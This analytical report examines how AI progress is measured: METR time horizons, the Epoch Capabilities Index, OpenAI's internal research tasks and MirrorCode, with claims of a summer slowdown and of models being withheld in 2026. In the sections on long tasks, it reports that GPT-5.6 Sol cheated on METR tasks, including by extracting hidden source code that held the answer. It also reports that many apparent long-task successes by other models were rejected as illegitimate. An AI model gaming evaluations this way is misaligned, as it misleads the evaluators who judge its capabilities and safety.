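These results are stronger evidence against the two published curves than against the general idea. Ge and colleagues allowed for new breakthroughs, each adding another S-curve, so their account could fit almost any later growth in hindsight. It would become testable again only if someone said in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how much it should add.

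### Slower growth on real research work

A different challenge comes from work inside AI companies. Naam argues that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew dramatically more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rates changed as follows:

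| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the two groups of tasks count as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, METR's formula converts these rates to a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. That is slower than METR's estimates for the period since 2023 on the current tasks, but faster than its estimate for the one since 2019.

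The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Success nearly tripled on the longer tasks and doubled on the shorter ones, which flattens the fitted curve and limits the rise in the 80% horizon. This agrees with Naam's claim, but the calculation is fragile because it fits a curve to only two points, and the 80% horizon lies well outside the range of task lengths they cover. OpenAI would need to publish success rates on tasks under two hours to show whether reliability on short tasks really improved so little.

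The length of the time horizons supports Naam's view more clearly than their growth does. METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6, which came out in February, is 12 hours. But in March, OpenAI's agents had a horizon of only about an hour on the company's research tasks.

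## Why the longest time horizons are hard to measure

METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is much less certain than its estimates for earlier models, because METR has few tasks long enough to test a model that strong. A 50% horizon is easiest to measure when a model passes most of the shorter tasks and fails most of the longer ones, so that its success rate crosses 50% within the range of task lengths tested. If the model still passes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the fitted curve beyond them, and the estimate depends on how fast the success rate fell across the tasks it tested.

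Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, and the longest tasks in the set take eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to these two lengths gives:

| Success on eight-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 60% | 13 hours |
| 70% | 30 hours |
| 75% | 64 hours |
| 80% | 280 hours |

If a model's success rate on the eight-hour tasks rises from 75% to 80%, its time horizon becomes more than four times as long. In a group of 31 tasks, that rise is a difference of one or two tasks.

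Doing better on easy tasks can shorten the horizon. If the model in the third row succeeded on 95% of one-hour tasks instead of 90%, its horizon would drop from 64 hours to 28. Its success rate would then fall faster as tasks got longer, so the extended curve would reach 50% at a shorter task length.

### How few long tasks METR has

Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five tasks take 16 hours or more and none takes more than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* called even this enlarged set "nearly saturated".

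Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise, but only temporarily. When METR raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards, and the upper end of its interval was five times the estimate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, gives the interval as 5.3 to 60.6 hours. On METR's current fit, horizons have doubled every 129 days since 2023, so that interval covers about 15 months of progress. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* also complained that the chart could not show how far Opus 4.6 was ahead of the trend.

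### What METR corrected in March 2026

The mistake that METR corrected in March lay in the quantity its software maximised when it fitted each curve:

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve matches the results, and β is the slope. Subtracting β² penalizes steep curves. Statisticians call this regularization and often use it to keep a curve from fitting noise. With C set to 10, the penalty made the curves too flat. METR raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible, and Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

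The corrected curve still fits very short tasks badly, because it predicts almost certain success on them and models occasionally fail. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts heavily against the fit, so the fitted curve comes out flatter. To measure the effect, METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its scores.

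METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. One capped the chance of success at 99.5% to allow for odd failures on easy tasks. Another gave every model the same slope. A third used no formula and averaged the success rate on tasks within a factor of two of each length. The reasonable alternatives changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5, and most of them shortened it.

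METR also checked how well each method predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The shared slope predicted these results best, though several other methods, including METR's usual curve, came close. With a shared slope, Opus 4.6's horizon is a little over 8 hours.

### Errors in the human times

Errors in the task lengths probably also inflate the longest horizons. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times therefore probably include many whose times are too high, because an overestimate makes a task more likely to land in that group.

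METR estimated the effect by adding more random error to the task lengths, measuring how much Opus 4.6's horizon grew, and extrapolating back to zero error. This lowered the estimate from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. With the same adjustment, three other curves gave estimates between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Using only METR's private tasks lowered the range to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes.

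The adjustment is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. A simpler check, which counted every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours, shortened recent horizons by only 10% to 15%. All but the lowest few of these values for Opus 4.6 lie inside its published interval, but nearly all are below 12 hours. The errors had little effect on models before Opus 4.5, so correcting for them would also make recent growth look slower. If Opus 4.6's horizon were 7 hours 38 minutes, the doubling time since the first GPT-4 would be about 151 days instead of 138.

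METR considered the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these choices of method. The published intervals include this uncertainty, which often accounts for a factor of two in either direction.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimate in METR's data file is 17.4 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to pass METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement.

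OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem in June. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated on its tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR therefore had to decide how to score these runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
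| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating run as a failure can make the horizon too short, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding such runs avoids both errors, but it left METR with no results for several of the long tasks that matter most.

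The three values differ so much because Sol was close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. For a model with a horizon of 20 minutes, plenty of longer tasks would help determine its curve, so rescoring a few runs would change the estimate less. METR did not consider any of the three values robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

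Other models' results on long tasks need the same kind of checking. Metavert reports that METR rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes as illegitimate when it reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours for its Frontier Risk Report in May.

### What each value implies for the doubling time

The table shows the doubling times that these horizons would imply. One column starts from the original GPT-4 (3.5 minutes, March 2023) and the other from Claude Opus 4.5 (4.9 hours, corrected, November 2025).

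| Model | 50% horizon | Doubling time since GPT-4 | Doubling time since Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 138 days | 56 days |
| Mythos Preview, low end of interval | 8.5 hours | 156 days | 169 days |
| Mythos Preview, estimate | 17.4 hours | 136 days | 73 days |
| Mythos Preview, high end of interval | 55 hours | 113 days | 38 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 158 days | 178 days |
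| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs left out | 71 hours | 117 days | 55 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | Under 99 days | Under 37 days |

Measured from GPT-4, even the extreme values imply a doubling time of roughly three to five months, which agrees reasonably well with METR's fitted 129 days (interval 104 to 158). Measured from Opus 4.5, the values for Sol alone imply doubling times from about five weeks to nearly six months. The measurements of spring and summer 2026 therefore support the trend since 2023 but cannot show whether growth sped up or slowed down then.

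### Whether the 80% horizon avoids the problem

A model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon, so it still lies well within the range of METR's tasks. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 3.1 hours, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours. The upper end is about four times the lower end, compared with more than six times for its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon also rose less abruptly in early 2026. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, it grew 43%, from 49 minutes to 70, while the 50% horizon grew 145%.

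However, the 80% horizon depends even more on the shape of the curve. Other reasonable curves changed Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by a factor of two. Giving the model perfect scores on the shortest tasks nearly doubled it, to more than two hours. Errors in the human times make the 50% horizon too long but the 80% horizon too short, by perhaps 20%. One contributor to the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* thought that estimates of 80% horizons already depended mainly on the analyst's prior assumptions.

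Models can also rank differently on the 50% and 80% horizons. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a 50% horizon of 6.4 hours, about half that of Opus 4.6, but its 80% horizon of 90 minutes is longer than Opus 4.6's.

There will eventually be too few long tasks to measure the 80% horizon as well. If it doubles every 129 days from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in April 2026, it will reach 16 hours in about February 2027. A 99% horizon would remain measurable for longer, but METR decided against reporting one because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

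### What MirrorCode can replace

METR and Epoch AI developed MirrorCode, a test of much longer work in which a model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the first results in April 2026, and the full benchmark of 25 programs followed in June. The model gets the program's documentation, some sample inputs and a copy of the program that it can run. Its own version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, the model never sees about a third of these tests, so it cannot pass by memorizing the right outputs.

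One of the programs is gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer working without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. Epoch AI considered this near-perfect, although its strict rule requires a model to pass them all. On one of the largest programs, a single run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

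These results are good evidence that models can complete some programming projects far longer than anything in TH1.1. Models can also still improve on MirrorCode, since the best one scored 56% in Epoch AI's July report. According to Import AI (2026), leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. The two scores may not be directly comparable, because Epoch AI used different programs, programming languages and computing budgets for its paper and its leaderboard.

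MirrorCode cannot simply extend METR's chart, though. The top of the estimated range for gotree is 8.5 times the bottom, or about three doublings. At 129 days per doubling, that range spans about 13 months of progress. The task is also unusually well suited to AI, because the model can check its work at any time against the original program, which shows exactly what the new one should do, and few long projects have such a reference.

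The models' training data may also have included the original programs, since most of the code is public. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed to rebuild some they had memorized. Memorization therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, but Epoch AI could not rule out that it helped.

The research tasks inside OpenAI have a different advantage, which is that success rates are still far from the ceiling. In October 2026, agents failed about two-thirds of the four- to eight-hour tasks. But the results depend heavily on the mix of work. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The overall rate could therefore rise or fall because researchers gave agents different kinds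 of tasks, even if the agents themselves hadn't changed.

### The new tasks of November 2026

METR added no new models to its public chart between 8 May and early October 2026, although several stronger ones came out. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published their results from the expanded set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about one working week. The same report put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

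If Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, horizons doubled about every 121 days between Opus 4.6 in February and Astra in September, which roughly agrees with the earlier measurements. The comparison is approximate because METR used different tasks for the two models.

Newsroom America noted that the new tasks also rely on estimates of how long people would need to complete them. The tasks are now long enough to challenge the strongest models, but errors in those estimates could still distort the models' time horizons.

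Astra's result makes the highest value for GPT-5.6 Sol, more than 270 hours in June, look implausible. That is almost seven times the September horizon of Astra, a newer flagship model from the same company. The value of 71 hours is harder to dismiss because its interval starts at 13 hours.

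## Whether progress slows in the summer

Two of the best-known flat stretches in AI progress fell in or soon after a summer. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to widespread disappointment, and the Epoch Capabilities Index hardly moved for the next three months. In 2026 the index went 12 weeks without a new record, from 9 June to the start of September. If progress slowed every summer, an analyst who measured from spring to autumn would find a lower rate than one who measured from autumn to spring, and could mistake a seasonal slowdown for a change in the trend.

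### The reception of GPT-5

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, and many people expected a comparable leap. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collected some of the headlines that followed. New Scientist said the modest gains suggested that progress was slowing, the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall, and The New Yorker asked what would happen if it didn't get much better. Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, declared the "Doomer narratives" wrong, and Trump soon allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China. Obsolete linked both events to disappointment with GPT-5, but showed only that they happened afterward.

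Newport made the fullest argument for a slowdown in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a summary of his New Yorker article. He repeated the argument from late 2024 that scaling up pre-training was bringing smaller gains, and added that companies had turned instead to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. He thought this raised scores on specific benchmarks but did not produce the broad leaps of earlier years. Gary Marcus told him that few companies seemed to find the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024. Neither the index nor the time horizon directly measures usefulness at work, so neither is enough to refute Marcus's claim.

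On Epoch AI's index, however, GPT-5's record score was almost exactly on the trend line for reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted that line later and included GPT-5, but it was only one of 13 records. GPT-5 scored 2.5 points higher than o3-pro, which had come out two months earlier, and the trend would predict about that much improvement in that time.

Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from comparing it with rivals only a few months old, whereas people remembered GPT-4 as an advance on much older models. GPT-5 scores 24 points more than GPT-4 on the index. When Obsolete asked New Scientist's reporter which benchmarks showed smaller gains, he named MMLU and a programming test called HumanEval. GPT-4 had already scored 86% on MMLU and 67% on HumanEval, so neither test left room for another gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On SWE-bench Verified, which left far more room for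 improvement, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

Obsolete reported signs of a relative slowdown in METR's original time horizons, which grew by 3,230% from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by 2,640% from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the earlier step took 34 months and the later one 29, so growth was slightly faster in the later period, with time horizons doubling every 6.1 months instead of every 6.7.

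GPT-5 did disappoint some people who followed the measurements closely. A few weeks before the release, Greenblatt's *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025 and 2026?* (2025) predicted a horizon of 2.75 hours, and said that more than 6 hours would show that reinforcement learning was bringing unusually fast progress. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. In his later post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He no longer expected a large acceleration, but he did not conclude that progress had stalled.

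Ordinary users also complained that OpenAI had removed its older models without warning when it launched GPT-5. According to Newport, more than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. The strongest version of GPT-4o in Epoch AI's table scores 129.4, more than 20 points below GPT-5, so these users evidently valued qualities that the index does not measure.

The doubts lasted into the autumn. In mid-October, TBPN Digest (2025), which summarizes a technology talk show, reported a discussion of whether progress had stalled. One speaker thought progress only seemed to have stalled, because models had become so good on public tests that further gains were hard to see. Google released Gemini 3 Pro five weeks later.

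### Claims of a yearly lull

The AI Daily Brief's *The Annual AI Slowdown Panic is Here* (2026) claimed that a panic about slowing AI progress arrives every summer. Its examples were ChatGPT's first monthly fall in use in 2023 and the fear in 2024 that pre-training had stopped yielding improvements. For 2025, it cited the reception of GPT-5 and an MIT study claiming that 95% of corporate AI projects failed. It expected the 2026 panic to be about the rising cost of using AI.

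These are examples of public mood, and two of them concern how much people used AI or gained from it. The 2024 example also fits a summer slowdown poorly, because the main reports that scaling was producing smaller gains appeared in November.

Interconnects' *Some ideas for what comes next (Jun. 2025)* (2025) made the narrower claim that summer is always a slow time for releases in the technology industry. It correctly guessed that OpenAI would not release GPT-5 or its promised open model until August. It also warned that progress was becoming harder to judge from benchmarks, citing Claude 4 as a model that had improved much more in real use than in test scores. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4 scored only 1.2 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

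In August 2026, Siegler wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed to be "sort of paused". He compared the moment to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake.

### Gains by season

Epoch AI does not publish seasonal figures, but subtraction gives them. The table shows how many points the frontier gained in each three-month period. All figures use the 1 September 2026 edition, and each row starts in June of the year shown.

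| | June to August | September to November | December to February | March to May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 2024–25 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 2025–26 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 2026 | 0.8 | | | |
| Average | 1.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

Summer had the smallest gain in each of the three complete years, though in 2023 it tied with autumn. The average summer gain was about a third of the average for the other seasons. If the 13 gains were assigned to seasons at random, the four summers would have a total this low about once in 18 tries. This is weak evidence of a summer slowdown at best, because people would also have noticed a slow spring, autumn or winter. The chance that at least one season would look this slow may be as high as one in five.

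The summer of 2023 is weak evidence for a summer slowdown, because progress was flat for the whole year around it. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days, from March 2023 to the end of February 2024, a run that Epoch AI highlighted in its July 2026 newsletter. In March 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, predicted that the year since GPT-4 would be the slowest for some time, in a remark Willison quoted on his blog. The index supports his prediction so far, since the frontier rose 16 points in the following year.

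In 2025 the difference between summer and the next two seasons was 0.1 or 0.2 points, much smaller than the errors in the scores. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's index gave Gemini 3 Pro 154.0 rather than 153.1. Using that score would raise the autumn gain from 3.1 points to 4.0. A later edition may change the early figures more. Globaia, a dashboard that draws on Epoch AI's data, gives GPT-4 a score of 122, about 4 points below its September value.

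Small errors could also change the result for 2026. Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, scored 161.6 (90% interval 158.9 to 164.7). The frontier was 161.7 at the end of May. If Opus 5's true score were at the top of its interval, the summer gain would have been 3.0 points instead of 0.8.

### Moving the window by two weeks

The seasonal pattern depends heavily on the start dates chosen for the seasons. The next table uses the same scores but starts each season about two weeks later, on the 15th of the month.

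| | 15 June to 15 September | 15 September to 15 December | 15 December to 15 March | 15 March to 15 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 2024–25 | 7.8 | 0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 2025–26 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 2026 | About 4.5 | | | |
| Average | 3.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Summer now ties with spring as the fastest season, and autumn becomes the slowest. The gain for summer 2024 rises from 1.2 points to 7.8 because summer now includes 12 September, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. The gain for autumn 2024 falls from 6.6 points to zero because o1-mini now counts towards summer and OpenAI released o1 on 17 December, two days after the autumn period ended.

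The summer of 2026 changes for the same reason. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The gain of 4.5 points is the difference between Claude Fable 5's score in the 1 September edition and the 167 that Epoch AI gave Astra later that month, so it mixes two editions. Using Epoch AI's other September score for Astra, 166, would reduce the gain to 3.5 points. Even that is about what the trend of 14 points a year would produce in three months.

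The apparent summer lull arises mostly because a summer that ends in August excludes launches in the first half of September. Developers spend many months building a model, so a real seasonal effect on research should still appear when the dates that define summer shift by two weeks.

### The autumn gap of 2025

The flat stretch after GPT-5 lasted well beyond the summer. GPT-5 Pro raised the frontier by only 0.3 points in October. On 13 November OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which scored 149.6, below the frontier of 150.3. The trend line had reached 153.9 by that day. It had passed 150.3 in mid-August, so the frontier was about three months behind the trend.

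Nobody could have measured this exact gap at the time, because Epoch AI also used later records to fit the line. A line fitted to only the seven reasoning records released by then reaches 152.9 on 13 November. The frontier was two and a half months behind that line.

It caught up within four weeks:

| Date | Frontier model | ECI | Trend line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
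| 7 October | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 152.4 | −2.2 |
| 13 November | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 153.9 | −3.6 |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 154.1 | −1.0 |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 | +0.1 |

From 7 August to 13 November the frontier rose at about 1 point a year, and from 13 November to 11 December at 62 points a year. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of how fast AI was improving. Over the whole period, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro, the rate was close to 15 points a year.

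### Why the frontier falls behind between records

Epoch AI's trend line runs through the scores of record-setting models on their release days, when the frontier, or the highest score so far, has just jumped. The frontier then stays flat until the next record while the line rises about 1.2 points a month, so the frontier falls behind the line between records.

The 13 reasoning records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 came 53 days apart on average. Even if every record had fallen exactly on the trend line, the frontier would have been about 2 points below it just before a typical new release, and about a month behind it on a randomly chosen day. The current record will therefore usually be below the trend, even when the pace has not changed.

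The largest shortfall since reasoning models arrived came in December 2024, when the frontier was 4.3 points below the line on the day before OpenAI released o1. The November 2024 headlines about a scaling wall appeared during this shortfall. At the end of August 2026, the frontier was 2.7 points below the line.

Epoch AI's 90% prediction band can mislead in the same way, because it applies only to new records, not to the frontier on every date. On 13 November 2025 the band ran from 151.2 to 157.7, above the frontier of 150.3. The prediction had not failed, because no company released a record model that day. The next record model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored well inside the band.

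The band also cannot show a slowdown soon after a record. In 2026, its lower edge did not pass Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 until 17 September. Any new record before then would have been within or above the band, however small the improvement, because it had to beat 162.5. Even if progress had stopped completely on 9 June, the band would not have shown it that summer.

### Time horizons in 2025

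METR's series doesn't show a slowdown in the summer of 2025. In the January 2026 edition, which uses the current set of tasks, horizons doubled every 137 days from o3 in April to GPT-5 in August, and every 188 days from then to Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Growth was faster in the first period, which included most of the summer.

The difference between the two rates is too small to trust. They would be equal if Opus 4.5's horizon were 371 minutes instead of 320, and 371 is well within METR's interval for that model, 170 to 729 minutes. The order also reverses on METR's old tasks, which show slower progress in the summer and faster progress in the autumn.

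METR's data are even less useful for the summer of 2026, because its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

### Finished models and release dates

Both measures date a model by its public release, although its developer may have had it for months. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. If the April version had been released in December, its score would have been about 6 points above the trend line. The winter gain in the first seasonal table would have risen from 6.0 points to 10.4, and the spring gain would have fallen from 4.4 to zero. OpenAI may have kept training o3 after announcing it, so the real difference was probably smaller, but the timing of a single release can clearly change the seasonal gains.

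A similar gap between finished and released models existed around GPT-5. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A commenter on Greenblatt's post noted that GPT-5 would not include this advance. Greenblatt doubted that the same methods would help much with software work. Interconnects had suggested in June that the leading companies kept much larger models private, partly because their customers preferred cheaper ones.

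In 2026 safety concerns became another reason to hold models back. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so independent evaluators could not test it, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains. The public model, Claude Fable 5, was also hard to measure, because when its safeguards flagged a prompt, evaluators had to count the task as a failure or pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded this switch on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. Either approach can make a record-setting model look weaker than it is and its successor's gain look larger.

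Withholding models makes progress look slower only while the delay before release is growing. If every company released every model exactly four months after finishing it, the frontier would rise at the same rate, just four months later. If the delay grew from three months to six over a year, the public would see nine months of progress in twelve, or 10.5 points instead of 14. Progress would appear to speed up if companies later shortened the delay.

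### The pauses of summer 2026

Government intervention could have delayed models in the summer of 2026. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger its releases for security reasons, according to Best Practice AI's news digest *Governments Plan Retraining, Samsung Pours Billions, and Apple Hikes Prices* (2026). The next day's edition, *Washington vets OpenAI clients, capital flees India, and engineers debug ghosts* (2026), reported that new customers for OpenAI's and Anthropic's most powerful models would need government approval.

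The companies also interrupted some of their training. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

These pauses explain little of why progress stalled over the summer. The frontier stopped rising after 9 June. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, before either company announced a pause, and both models fell just short of the record. GPT-6 Astra set a new record within a week of OpenAI's restart. Astra's knowledge extends only to April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, which suggests OpenAI had finished much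 of the model's basic training well before August. A pause in August could have delayed Astra by a few weeks, but was more likely to affect later models.

The pauses did no obvious harm to those later models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored well above the old trend line in November. The same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) described Google as releasing models increasingly often, and Gemini 4 Neon as a small improvement on its predecessor. Progress might have been even faster without the pauses, but we can't tell from the index.

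Companies also kept releasing models over the summer. Epoch AI lists 24 models from June to August 2026, the same number as from March to May. For 2025, it lists 15 from the summer and 12 from the autumn. Most developers improved on their own best scores during the flat summer of 2026. The table shows their gains, calculated before rounding.

| Developer | Best ECI by 31 May 2026 | Best ECI by 31 August 2026 | Gain |
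|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.7 | 161.7 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 157.7 | 162.5 | 4.8 |
| Google | 154.6 | 157.1 | 2.5 |
| Alibaba | 153.6 | 156.4 | 2.9 |
| Meta | 152.6 | 155.2 | 2.6 |
| xAI | 152.1 | 156.2 | 4.1 |
| Moonshot | 151.0 | 157.3 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | 149.2 | 155.2 | 5.9 |

Seven of the eight gained at least 2.5 points, while the frontier gained 0.8. This is good evidence against a general halt in AI development but weaker evidence about the frontier, because a company that is behind can copy methods that its rivals have already shown to work.

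OpenAI's zero, and so the flat summer of 2026, may be partly due to which versions Epoch AI could score. OpenAI's record in April came from GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 3 points more than the ordinary GPT-5.5. In March, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 2 points more than GPT-5.4. Epoch AI's table has no Pro version of GPT-5.6, only the ordinary Sol, which scored 161.1. A Pro version with a 2- or 3-point advantage would have scored 163 or 164 in July, on the trend line or slightly above it.

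### How long a real slowdown would take to show

Four summers are too few to establish a seasonal effect. One of them fell in a flat year, and the results for two of the others change completely when the window moves by two weeks. Summer may still have a small effect on release dates, since companies may prefer to launch products in September. There is no sign that the underlying research slows in summer.

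A single summer is also too short to reveal a lasting change of pace. Suppose the frontier had been on the trend line in June 2026, and progress had then slowed from 14 points a year to 7. Typical new records would not have started to fall below Epoch AI's band until about December.

A convincing slowdown would therefore need to last at least six months. By then a flat frontier would be about 7 points behind the trend, compared with 4.3 points in December 2024. If companies kept setting records but by smaller margins, two or more records in a row should fall below the band. Most developers' best scores should also flatten, which would make one company's launch schedule a less likely explanation. METR's time horizons should grow more slowly on a fixed set of tasks, and there should be no evidence that companies were holding back stronger models for longer than before.

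Since September 2024, the longest wait for a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been 104 days, from December to March. The only wait long enough to count as a slowdown is the 352 days when GPT-4 held the top score. METR's time horizons, measured on its current tasks, also barely grew during that period.

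## How far the two measures confirm each other

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons were both nearly flat in the year after GPT-4, and both have risen faster since. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI dated the break in trend to April 2024 for its own index and October 2024 for METR's horizons. The second measure adds less evidence of a speed-up if the same error or coincidence could have produced both breaks.

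### How closely the series move together

When Ho and colleagues developed the index, they fitted a straight line relating models' capability scores to the logarithm of their time horizons, using about 60% of the models that had both. On the remaining models, the fit had an R² of 0.85, so capability scores accounted for about 85% of the variation. The median R² for the 18 single benchmarks with enough shared models was 0.62. On their line, a gain of roughly 4.5 index points doubles the horizon. Epoch AI gave a similar figure, about 5 points per doubling, when it launched the index.

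Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which includes extra results from internal benchmarks. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistician reports an R² above 0.99 between that version and the logarithm of the 50% horizon. The statistician used this relationship to predict a horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7. METR estimated a shorter horizon, 17.4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, but that estimate is very uncertain.

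High correlations like these are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two series that rise steadily over time will correlate, as a child's height and the price of a house would over ten years. A stricter test is whether both measures sped up on the same date and by the same percentage, as they would if horizons were the index in other units. Epoch AI's estimated dates for the speed-up were six months apart, and its size was about 85% in the index but 40% in the horizons. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the measures may still reflect a single speed-up, but they agree less closely than the correlations suggest.

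### Whether AI capability has a usable scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, doubts that either bend shows a change in the pace of progress. Measuring pace requires a scale on which equal distances mean equal amounts, as on a thermometer. Epoch AI claims its index has this property. It says that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, although other things people care about may not rise in step with the index.

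Lewis objects that the distances between models on the index come from its S-shaped formula. A rise from 50% to 73% on a test counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88% only because Epoch AI chose that curve. Epoch AI's researchers also tried a curve that is straight in the middle and cut off at 0% and 100%. The two curves explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores, so the data gave no reason to prefer either. Lewis considers the problem fairly minor because changing the curve would mostly affect the gaps between neighbouring models, not the broad trend.

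Time horizons have a natural unit, but Lewis suspects that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. An adult can recall 7 × 8 in a second but might need weeks of study to answer a question from a graduate mathematics exam. A doctoral student might answer it in an hour, yet few people would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. If Lewis is right, each doubling of the horizon is an equal step in difficulty, and METR's exponential curve shows the same progress as Epoch AI's straight line. A reader of the essay objected that the two measures express the same thing in different units.

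Treating minutes as units of capability also leads to strange conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a corrected horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719, so the step between them would count as larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

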